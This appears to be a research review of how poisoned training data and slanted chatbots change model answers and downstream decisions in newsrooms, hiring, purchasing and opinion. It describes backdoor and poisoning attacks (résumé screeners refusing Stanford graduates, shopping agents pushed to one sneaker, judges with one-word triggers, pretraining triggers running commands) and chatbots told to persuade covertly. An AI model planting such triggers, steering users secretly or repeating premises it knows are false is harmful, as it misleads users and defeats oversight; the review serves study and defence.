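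The models received each request first on its own, then in up to ten versions with ordinary added context, such as the user's occupation, a word limit, or an instruction to leave out extra explanations. Chen and colleagues counted a model as having failed on a premise if it corrected the error in the plain request but treated it as fact in at least one of the longer versions. The eight models failed on between 19% and 90% of the premises they had corrected in the plain request.

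In the main figures, each model had up to ten chances to fail. A separate experiment on six models, which seems to have used one combined version of each request, produced lower failure rates. The table shows both results for five of the models.

| Model | Corrected the error in the plain request | Of those, repeated it in at least one longer version | Repeated the error in the separate experiment, all premises |
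|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The last column is probably the better guide for a journalist who makes a request once, and its figures are still high for most of these models. The group ran these tests between January and March 2026, so newer models may do better or worse.

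Some kinds of context raised the rate of uncorrected errors much more than others. Information about the user, such as that they worked as a technology journalist, raised the average rate by only 0.4 percentage points, while a length limit raised it by 8.9 and an instruction to leave out extra material raised it by 10.1. All the context together raised it by 32.6. Four of the models repeated the error in 63 to 90% of cases when asked for text ready to publish. Editors routinely make requests like these. For Gemini and DeepSeek, a limit of 3,000 words had at least as much effect as one of 50, so a lack of space for a correction can't be the only reason the models left errors uncorrected.

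Chen and colleagues argue that the models recognise the error but do not act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal numbers for the false claim were almost identical with and without the extra instructions, and the model assigned the claim a similarly low probability in both cases. This evidence is less convincing than it seems, because the model processes text from left to right, so instructions that follow a claim cannot change the numbers it has already computed for that claim. Simpler and better evidence is that the same models usually corrected the same claims when the extra instructions were absent.

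Adding an instruction to check facts led Qwen3.5-9B to correct only 20.5% of the errors it had previously let through, and did not help Llama 3.1 8B at all. Adjusting Qwen's internal numbers as it wrote raised the figure to 58.2%, but lowered its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 77.6% to 61.0%. Users would probably get better results by asking whether the premise is true in a separate request before asking for the text. This works only if the model has learned the right answer, and a model trained on enough false text may not have.

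### The missing test of newsroom tools

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons the training data of a newsroom's own summarising or drafting tool. The closest experiment concerns scientific reports, and its AI systems retrieved the false data rather than being trained on it. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers made false datasets available to AI agents (programs that search and carry out tasks on their own) and asked the agents to investigate a question. In 49.56% of runs, the final report contained the false findings without any warning. The rate was 62.0% for agents using Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex.

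The attack needed only a dataset with an unsupported description file. It used no fake publications, and the user's request did not mention the dataset. Data that exaggerated an effect worked about as well as data that denied it. Some agents questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset while accepting the false one. This suggests that access to a true source, which helped in the bushfire study, may help much less when the system has to choose between it and a false one.

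A newsroom could catch more or fewer false briefings than this experiment suggests. Reporters often know their subject and can call the police, and an editor usually reads the copy before publication. But a brief on a minor story may get only a quick look, and the false bushfire briefings were short, plainly written and attributed to the police.

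## Experiments on decisions computed from a model's answers

An editor can catch a false brief by reading it, but in many systems no one sees the model's answer. A program uses it to sort an application, raise an alert or choose a supplier. If right answers reliably led to right decisions and wrong answers to wrong ones, a company could check such a system by asking the model about the facts its decisions depend on. Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to test whether answers and decisions are linked in this way.

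### How the card game works

They first continued training eight open models on statements about capital cities. For a set of target countries, the altered text named the wrong capital, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". The matched controls trained on the same number of extra statements naming the true capital. Neither text mentioned the game.

Each round uses eight city cards: the true capital, the false one from the training text, and six others. Each card has a seven-digit code of 0s and 1s, and any two codes differ in exactly four places. For each digit, a program lists the four cities whose code has a 1 in that place and asks the model whether the country's capital is among them. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so the seven answers also form a code. A fixed rule picks the card whose code differs from the answers in the fewest places.

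In a made-up board for France, the first question lists Paris, Madrid, Cairo and Oslo. A model that answers every question correctly produces 1010101, the code for Paris. If it gets only the first question wrong, it produces 0010101.

| City | Code | Places that differ from 0010101 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1010101 | 1 |
| Berlin | 0110011 | 3 |
| Rome | 0000000 | 3 |
| Lima | 0001111 | 3 |
| Tokyo | 0111100 | 3 |
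| Madrid | 1100110 | 5 |
| Cairo | 1011010 | 5 |
| Oslo | 1101001 | 5 |

Paris is still the nearest, so the error doesn't change the result. The codes for Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. Berlin wins outright only if the model answers at least three of those four as if Berlin were the capital. If it answers two that way, the cities tie, and the rule breaks the tie using how strongly the model favoured each answer.

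Mixed answers can also lead to a city unrelated to the false statements. If the model answers questions 1 and 2 as if Berlin were the capital and also gets question 4 wrong, it produces 0111101, which is one place away from Tokyo and three places away from both Paris and Berlin.

For each question, the program compares the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" as the continuation, instead of having the model write out an answer. It then does the same for the other four cities and subtracts one result from the other, which cancels any general preference for one of the two words. Because the questions and the rule are fixed, a different pick on the same board can come only from different answers.

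### False answers and false picks

The table gives the results after training on 1,000 false statements per country, averaged over five runs for each model. The direct probe compared the true and false capitals as endings for simple sentences.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probe | False capital picked in game, control | False capital picked in game, false training | Correct picks, control | Correct picks, false training |
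|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
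| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct probes, but in the game they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Six of the models were also trained on 4,000 false statements per country, and even then they picked the false capital on at most 19.6% of boards.

The rule's tolerance of errors explains only part of this gap. The smallest model chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when it had to pick from all eight cities. On a single game question for which the true and false capitals require different answers, it favoured the answer that fits the false capital on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for models trained on true statements. Most of the drop comes from changing the question from "which city?" to "is it one of these four?", before the rule corrects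 any errors.

The models may have learned the wording of the false statements more than the claim itself. The false statements in the small Qwen runs came from only five sentence templates, and Slocum and colleagues found that models rely less on a planted claim in indirect tasks when the documents all paraphrase one description. More varied false text might have changed more picks. The true statements left in the training text are a less likely explanation. When Tian and Rizoiu removed them in one run at each of two model sizes, the false capital did not win more often.

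The false capital had more influence when the model first had to write it down. Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned models with 1.5 billion parameters for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When they asked for the answer alone, the models gave the one that fits the false capital once in 231 questions. When they asked the models to name the capital first, it happened 63 times. Asked for the currency of Chile's capital, one model gave the Chilean peso in the short format, but in the longer one it named Berlin and then the euro. A system that makes a model write out intermediate steps may therefore carry a planted fact further than one that asks only for the result. (In the short format, the model could also recall Chile's currency without using the capital at all.)

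### Wrong picks that match neither capital

Training on false data lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and in seven of the eight models this drop was larger than the rise in how often the model picked the false answer. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points.

In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on questions that separate the two capitals fell from 68.7% to 54.7%, while accuracy on questions that put both capitals in the same group rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%. This suggests that the model answered partly as if one city were the capital and partly as if the other were. Mixing answers this way can lead to a third card, as in the Tokyo example. In a separate Gemma run with 128 false statements per country, accuracy fell sharply on both kinds of question, which looks more like a general loss of skill.

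An investigator looking only for decisions that match the planted claim would miss much of this damage. Even in the two smaller Qwen models, the false capital made up only about a third of the wrong picks.

### Facts that pass a direct probe and still change decisions

A company that tests its model is more likely to worry about the opposite failure, in which the model passes the test but decides wrongly. To look for it, Tian and Rizoiu used a lower dose of 500 false statements per country, at which the two smaller Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. (Each case is one country in one training run.)

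In the smallest model, 63 boards moved from the true capital to the false one. Facts that had passed the probe accounted for 45% of all cases and 26 (41%) of the changed boards, so passing gave almost no protection. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, facts that had passed accounted for 12 of 18 changed boards. Chance differences between two models trained on true statements produced far fewer such changes, averaging 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the larger one.

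The probe misses these cases because it records only which answer ranks first. For the facts that passed in the smallest model, the false answer's average log-probability was 18.4 below the true answer's before training and only 0.15 below afterward. By the preference formula introduced earlier, the preference for the false answer rose from about one in a hundred million to 0.46. For facts that failed, the false answer ended 0.30 above the true one, a preference of about 0.57. Both groups moved by similar amounts and ended close to equal preference, on opposite sides of it.

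Reporting the preference rather than a pass or a fail would show that something had changed, but it would not reliably identify the decisions at risk. Across 12 combinations of model, dose and training run, the correlation between a country's score and its change in decisions ranged from -0.63 to +0.77. Each combination covered only 11 countries, so a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

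### Cut-offs applied to a reported number

Many automatic decisions compare a number with a cut-off, so different wrong numbers can lead to the same wrong decision. Tian and Rizoiu studied this with the models whose bushfire briefings had repeated the arson story. They asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires and compared each reply with cut-offs of 50 and 100. The true number, 24, is below both. Three models answered 16 questions each, which gave 48 replies and, with two cut-offs per reply, 96 decisions.

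Early in training, the models trained on misleading posts gave the figure 183 in 22 of 48 replies. By the end they gave it in only three, but wrong decisions had risen from 78 to 86 of 96. Fifteen of the 22 replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is still above both cut-offs.

Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 during training on misleading posts, but they rose more during training on neutral text, from 55 to 68, so the first rise is not good evidence that the posts did harm. The final counts are more informative, with 86 decisions wrong after misleading posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts. The misleading posts therefore probably made decisions worse. Half of the decisions were still wrong after corrected posts, and no model in any group gave the true number at the end of training.

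Tian and Rizoiu suggest that the models lost the exact figure but kept the gist that it was large. This can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on neutral text instead of the posts often gave 133 too. The result also depends on the cut-offs. With a cut-off of 150, the change from 183 to 133 would have turned wrong decisions into right ones.

### Retraining on neutral or true text

Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on other subjects, a method called replay, did not remove a planted claim about a country's capital. In Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 of 165 after 2,048 further training steps on text that left out the target countries. In single runs on fresh background text, Llama still named the false capital in 11 of 12 answers and Gemma in all 12. Training on the true statements removed it from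 all of these answers.

Correcting a model's answers did not always lead it to make good decisions. In the most striking trial, again with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, false statements had replaced every true statement about 11 countries. After an equal amount of training on true statements, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons, so they would have passed a factual audit. But they picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same retraining scored 88.4%.

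Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions built on it. That wording is a little misleading, because the poisoned models scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game before the correction. The false training had left most decisions intact, and retraining on the truth then broke them. The retraining did not harm clean models, and replay did far less damage to poisoned ones, so the harm seems to come from combining false training with the correction.

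The corrected models answered "true" to about half the questions whether or not "true" was correct, so their answers carried almost no information. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they picked on only 25 of 825 boards. It is unclear why they answered this way, but Tian and Rizoiu plan to test whether it matters that each false capital in this trial was also the true capital of another target country.

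The evidence for this failure comes from three runs of one small model, which is too little to show that it is typical. The researchers planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact, but in six of them the models played the game too poorly to be worth poisoning. In two of the other three, some clean models also fell below the required score after correction, so the losses there can't be blamed on poisoning.

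A second trial added 1,000 false statements per country but kept the 465 true ones. Correction brought both poisoned and clean models to 98.8% on the factual comparisons, while the poisoned models' game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some clean models also did worse after further training, and poisoned models sometimes did better than clean ones and sometimes worse. This trial is the better guide to poisoning through the web, where an attacker can add false pages but cannot delete the true ones. The harsher result of the first trial is more relevant to a company whose records contain a systematic error and little else on the subject.

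Even in the milder trial, correction did not return the models to their original state. The true capital ended with a lead of about 5 in average log-probability, compared with 13 to 17 in corrected clean models. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital in the game, the previously poisoned ones picked it on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72. A developer who corrects a model would do well to retest its decisions as well as ask about the corrected fact.

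### How far the game resembles a business decision

Like some business software, the game uses a model to answer narrow questions and a separate program to act on the answers. But the game has unusual protection against mistakes because its seven questions overlap, so the other answers can outvote a wrong one. A purchasing system that asks a model once whether a supplier is under sanctions, and acts on the reply, lacks this protection. Its error rate could be much closer to that of the direct probe, particularly if its question resembles the planted text.

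Other features of the game probably exaggerate the risk. The model has to rely entirely on its memory, whereas a business would often put the relevant record in the prompt. In one small test, a corrected model picked the right card on 43 of 55 boards from memory and on all 55 when the prompt stated the true capital. False statements were also very concentrated in the training text. In the small Qwen runs, they made up about 35% of it at the dose of 1,000, far more than an attacker could hope to achieve on the web.

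The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a poisoned business system would fail. The results better support the conclusion that the error rate for one question cannot be used as the error rate for a decision that relies on the same fact in another form. A company would need to test the whole decision and, where possible, compare the results with those of a model trained on true text. When Tian and Rizoiu asked the Llama model to write its choice between two options, it gave unusable replies to all 768 questions even after training on true statements. Without that control, they could have mistaken unusable replies for an effect of poisoning.

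### Systems trained to buy, rank or reject

Researchers have also trained models to make the decision an attacker wants directly. In the case closest to an approval decision, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes a résumé screener built on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The model summarised each résumé, then judged whether the candidate suited the job. Poisoned examples trained it to refuse to summarise résumés from Stanford graduates. A refusal contains no qualifications, so the candidate scores badly.

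With 1% of the training data poisoned, the screener rejected 27 of 100 suitable Stanford graduates. It rejected only 2 when the researchers changed just the university's name. The attack doesn't require any false statements, so fact-checking the training data would not find it. Comparing otherwise identical applications would reveal it, but only if someone thought to vary the university.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, attacked a shopping agent in a simulated online store. They wanted it to choose one $690 sneaker whenever a user asked for sneakers, whatever the user's size or budget. They added only two poisoned shopping sessions to 200 normal ones, also about 1%, and tried 750 random pairs. The median pair had no effect at all, but the best one succeeded in 84% of tests. When the group trained a second model to predict which pairs would work, its best choice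 reached 91%. A company that tested its exposure with one random set of poisoned examples could easily conclude that it was safe. (The group counted a test as a success if the brand's name appeared in the session, which is a looser standard than a completed purchase.)

*BadJudge* (2025) examined models that score or rank other texts. Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data with a one-word trigger tripled the score of the attacker's entries. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, a model that ranks documents for a retrieval system put the attacker's document first 97% of the time. Such a ranking attack could determine which sources another model reads, even if that model's training data was clean.

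All three attacks altered data for a late stage of training, where a small number of examples can form a large share. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that text planted only in pretraining could also change an agent's actions. After clean post-training that included reinforcement learning, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, compared with 13.1% for a model with 600 million parameters. The planted preferences between companies, in contrast, mostly faded from the larger models after fine-tuning. Unlike those preferences, a trigger has no true text competing with it.

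Evidence on whether later training removes such behaviour is mixed. Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned chat model on 1,000 unrelated examples about cricket, and it still refused 19 to 27% of questions on the targeted subjects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, BadAgent, whose tasks included web shopping, attacks generally still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. However, BadAgent's main experiments had poisoned half of the fine-tuning data. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from complete removal to survival, and in some cases the planted behaviour took a different form.

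These experiments show that altered training data can control purchases, rankings and rejections. But the poisoned examples demonstrated or described the desired action itself, so it remains unclear whether a false fact alone would have the same effect. To test this more directly, researchers could train a purchasing agent on false reports about a supplier's safety record that never mention purchasing, then count how often the agent avoids that supplier.

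## Experiments on people who read or consult a slanted model

When a program acts on a model's answer automatically, nobody can catch a planted error before it affects the decision. But according to survey data in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they reject no applicant without human review. Such review protects applicants only if the reviewer corrects bad recommendations instead of adopting them.

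### Hiring with a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with help from simulated AI models. The researchers set how strongly each model favoured candidates of a particular race. The applicants were fictional White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men with equal qualifications.

People who worked alone or with neutral recommendations chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates, according to the trade publication HR Dive. People who used a moderately biased model made choices that matched its bias, and people who used a severely biased model made choices only slightly less biased than its recommendations. In an article for Brookings, the researchers conclude that rules requiring human review of important decisions do not solve the problem.

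Because the applicants were equally qualified, the bias was easy to measure, but the advice was also easy to follow. A reviewer with no other reason to prefer one applicant could take the suggestion without making a worse hire. Reviewers might be more likely to resist a recommendation to hire someone clearly less qualified, or a false statement that they could check.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to experienced managers. In *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, Norton (2026) calls the participants recruiters, but the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes them only as people.

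### Executives who consulted ordinary ChatGPT

A better-known experiment did use managers, but its model was not manipulated. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 executives and managers a chart of recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia. Each privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them to question ChatGPT or to talk in small groups, after which everyone submitted a revised forecast.

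The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts became more accurate. All the forecasts were about one company's shares, and optimism about another company's might have turned out to be right, so the changes in optimism and confidence are more informative than the change in accuracy.

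An ordinary slant in the model could explain the optimism. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expect recent trends in share prices to continue for too long. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic overall and gave too narrow a range of likely outcomes. An executive who asked about a rising share might well have received such a forecast.

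Gaps in training data may create a similar slant without an attacker. In a study by Charles C.Y. Wang of Harvard Business School, summarised by the blog Boing Boing, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's, and its errors were 13% larger. The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT's training data contained little of the negative coverage in Chinese media. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the study did not test whether investors would follow the advice.

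*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) also studied models with no people taking their advice. The models worked on the newsvendor problem, in which a manager must order stock before knowing the demand. They reproduced human biases and often amplified them. The paper recommends close human oversight, but the hiring experiment suggests that a human overseer may pass the bias on.

### Buyers and budget-setters

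Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied consumers choosing an e-book, rather than managers choosing a supplier. The 2,012 participants used either a search page or a chatbot, and expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

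| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The five models they used had similar effects. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them blandly, so checking its answers for false statements would have missed most of the slant.

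After choosing, participants could exchange the book for $1. Those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their book about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of persuaded participants who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. People may defend a purchase they made on slanted advice. But these books cost at most $10, and a company would presumably examine a large contract more closely.

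In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned the opposite way from their party.

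| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | -5.7 | -2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | -6.6 | -1.8 |

These changes of a few points came after conversations that averaged about five messages. Fisher and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the biased chatbots and the neutral one in 12 of 16 comparisons. Nearly half the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget, which suggests they treated it as an adviser. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different subjects, such as security or fairness.

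Participants had no personal stake in the imaginary city, and they used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. A real mayor would also have staff and a council who could object to the changes.

### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers altered a model's training data and then watched professionals use the model. They fine-tuned CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on insecure code, so that ordinary programming terms such as "sql query" triggered unsafe suggestions. In the studies above, by contrast, the researchers wrote the recommendations, hid instructions in the prompt or used an ordinary model.

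Oh and colleagues divided thirty software developers from three companies into three groups of ten. All of them completed three tasks. One group used a poisoned code generator, which wrote whole passages on request. Another used a poisoned completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed. The third had no AI tool. The researchers looked for four weaknesses in the developers' code. The numbers in brackets are how many developers took each weakness from the poisoned tool.

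| Weakness in the finished code | Code generator | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Open to database attack | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Open to system-command attack | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Developers with the code generator usually kept its unsafe code. But how often they kept it does not by itself measure the harm, because in the third row, nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake. The poisoning probably mattered more for the encryption mode and the system command, which most developers without a tool handled safely.

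The study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so its results cannot separate the effect of poisoning from that of using any code generator. In earlier research that Oh and colleagues cite, clean assistants also produced insecure code, and people who used them wrote less secure programs. The bracketed numbers are still informative because the developers accepted the particular code the researchers had planted.

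### Opinions after writing and conversation

A slanted model can also change what people think without recommending a decision. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favor or oppose social media.

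People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, which is a small effect, but the task took about six minutes.

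Current models can shift opinions more in a direct conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, models instructed to persuade by giving information moved agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved it by about 8 points.

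The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

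This suggests that a manager who discusses an unfamiliar subject with a model may be unable to tell when the model is wrong. It does not prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, because the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The smaller number may matter more for public opinion, but a manager who signs a contract on the day of the conversation does so while the effect is still close to its original size.

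### Whether noticing, warnings or expertise help

Most people in these experiments did not notice the slant. Only 22.3% of the people the openly persuasive shopping chatbot tried to influence reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. In the writing experiment, 10% of people who agreed with the assistant's slant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Managers may therefore find it hardest to catch a planted claim that fits what they already suspect.

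Recognising a chatbot's bias may not protect people from it. In the budget study, 54% of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their choices and those of people who did not. The comparison is weak because each group had about 100 people and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversation, when a person's answer could depend on how much the chatbot had already influenced them.

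The shopping experiment gives better evidence on warnings. When people were told in advance that the chatbot would promote sponsored books, and those books were labelled, the share who chose one was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margins of error allow for anything from no reduction to one of roughly 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the version they compare it with. A warning may help a little, but more than half the participants who received it still chose a sponsored book. Disclosing only that a message comes from an AI seems to do no better, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

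Expertise did not reliably protect people. In the programming study, three of the four security specialists with the completion tool accepted its weak encryption mode. None of the six other developers did, and they had mostly copied safe examples from the web. Specialists told Oh and colleagues that they knew about the risks but had concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available. The study was too small to show that specialists do worse, but it does show that busy people may not look for a danger they know about. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less influenced in parts of the budget study, but the pattern was weak and inconsistent.

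People may also check a model's answers less when the model is generally good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to argue that recruiters have less reason to stay alert as their AI tools improve. Poisoning often leaves a model's scores on ordinary tests almost unchanged, so the manager may have good reason to trust it on other subjects.

Consulting an independent source looks more promising. It could explain why the developers who searched the web first copied less poisoned code and why the executives who talked to colleagues made better forecasts. The evidence is weaker for the common advice to write down one's own view before asking the model. The executives did this, and the forecasts of those who consulted ChatGPT still got worse.

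### Why a slanted prompt is not a poisoned model

Most of these experiments measure the effects of a model that is already slanted. A hidden instruction can tell a chatbot to pursue one goal in every answer and adapt its arguments to the user. Poisoned text more often plants a claim or a preference, which may appear in only some answers. In the pretraining experiments, planted preferences for one company over another mostly faded from the larger models after fine-tuning. The 61.2% of people who chose a sponsored book therefore cannot be used to estimate what poisoning would achieve.

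Jakesch and colleagues used prompts to give their assistant an opinion. They also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did not consistently produce the intended opinion. Later researchers have had more success training models to maintain a false claim when challenged. It remains uncertain whether such a model would raise the claim at the right moment in a conversation about a contract or a budget.

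No known experiment has tested whether poisoned training data changes managers' choices. The programming study comes closest, but it concerns code and has no unpoisoned assistant for comparison. A direct test would give managers the same decision to make and randomly assign each of them either a model trained on false reports or a matched model trained on true ones.

### A small shift across many users

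Even a weak effect on each decision could matter if many companies rely on the same model. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that someone plants false reports about one supplier, and assume that:

- 10,000 managers each ask the same model once whether to keep the supplier.
- The poisoning changes 5% of the answers from "keep" to "drop".
- Of the managers who receive a changed answer, 40% change their decision because of it.
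- A human adviser has 20 clients, who follow changed advice at the same rate.

The 40% is close to the 39-point gap between the persuasive chatbot and the search page in the book experiment, which is a loose guide to business purchases. The 5% is a guess. The number of decisions that change is then

model: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 200

one adviser who misleads every client: 20 × 0.40 = 8

The comparison flatters human advice, because 10,000 managers would need 500 such advisers. If each adviser had a 5% chance of being wrong, their errors would also change about 200 decisions on average. But separate advisers would not all make the same mistake. If their errors were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the supplier, the gains and losses would mostly cancel. The typical net effect (one standard deviation) would be

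√(500 × 0.05 × 8²) = 40 decisions in either direction

The supplier would lose all 200 because of the poisoned model. A shared accidental slant, such as too much optimism about rising shares, would add up in the same way.

The result depends heavily on the guess about how many answers change. If poisoning altered only 0.5% of them, the supplier would lose 20 customers. That is more than it would lose through a single bad adviser, but fewer than it might gain or lose through the ordinary mistakes of 500 advisers.

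## Observations of chatbots in public use

The supplier example depends on a guess about how often poisoning changes a model's answers. Several groups have tried to measure this in chatbots in public use. Between 5% and 57% of answers repeated a false claim or relied on a dubious source, depending on the test, but the groups asked different questions and counted different things. Most of the answers they describe probably drew on web pages the chatbot had just looked up, rather than on its training data.

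### How to tell training from retrieval

A false claim in a chatbot's answer may come from the model's weights, a retrieved page or the user's question. The simplest check is to switch search off and ask again. If the claim appears only with search on, it almost certainly came from a retrieved page. If it also appears with search off, it came from the weights or the wording of the question.

Asking a chatbot a question once in each condition is not enough, because its answers vary. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put the same questions to several copies of each chatbot. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed about 17% of the time on whether to support a false claim.

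A tester can also check the citations. A link to a page that makes the claim suggests that the chatbot found the claim through retrieval. The tester has to open the page to confirm that it makes the claim, because chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, as Alyukov and colleagues point out.

A model cannot have learned a claim in training if the claim first appeared after the model's training cutoff, which is the date of the latest material in its training data. If the claim appeared earlier, training is one possible source.

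| What the tester sees | Most likely source of the claim |
|---|---|
| The claim is newer than the training cutoff and appears only with search on | A retrieved page |
| The claim appears only when the question assumes it | The question |
| The claim appears with search off, in answers to neutral questions | The model's weights |

Even the last result could be an ordinary error. The case for poisoning is stronger if the model also repeats details found only in the false story, such as an invented name.

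### Claims that testers and advertisers planted

Deliberate tests are the easiest cases to classify because the tester knows when the claim first appeared. In 2026, a BBC reporter published a false claim about his talent for eating hot dogs, and chatbots were repeating it within about a day. No developer would have retrained a model on the page so quickly, so the chatbots must have retrieved it. Google has since changed its policy on such manipulation. In a similar case in China in March 2026, chatbots recommended a fitness tracker that did not exist. A search summary also repeated a false claim about Donald Trump from a Reddit group. This is almost by definition a case of retrieval, because such summaries are built from search results.

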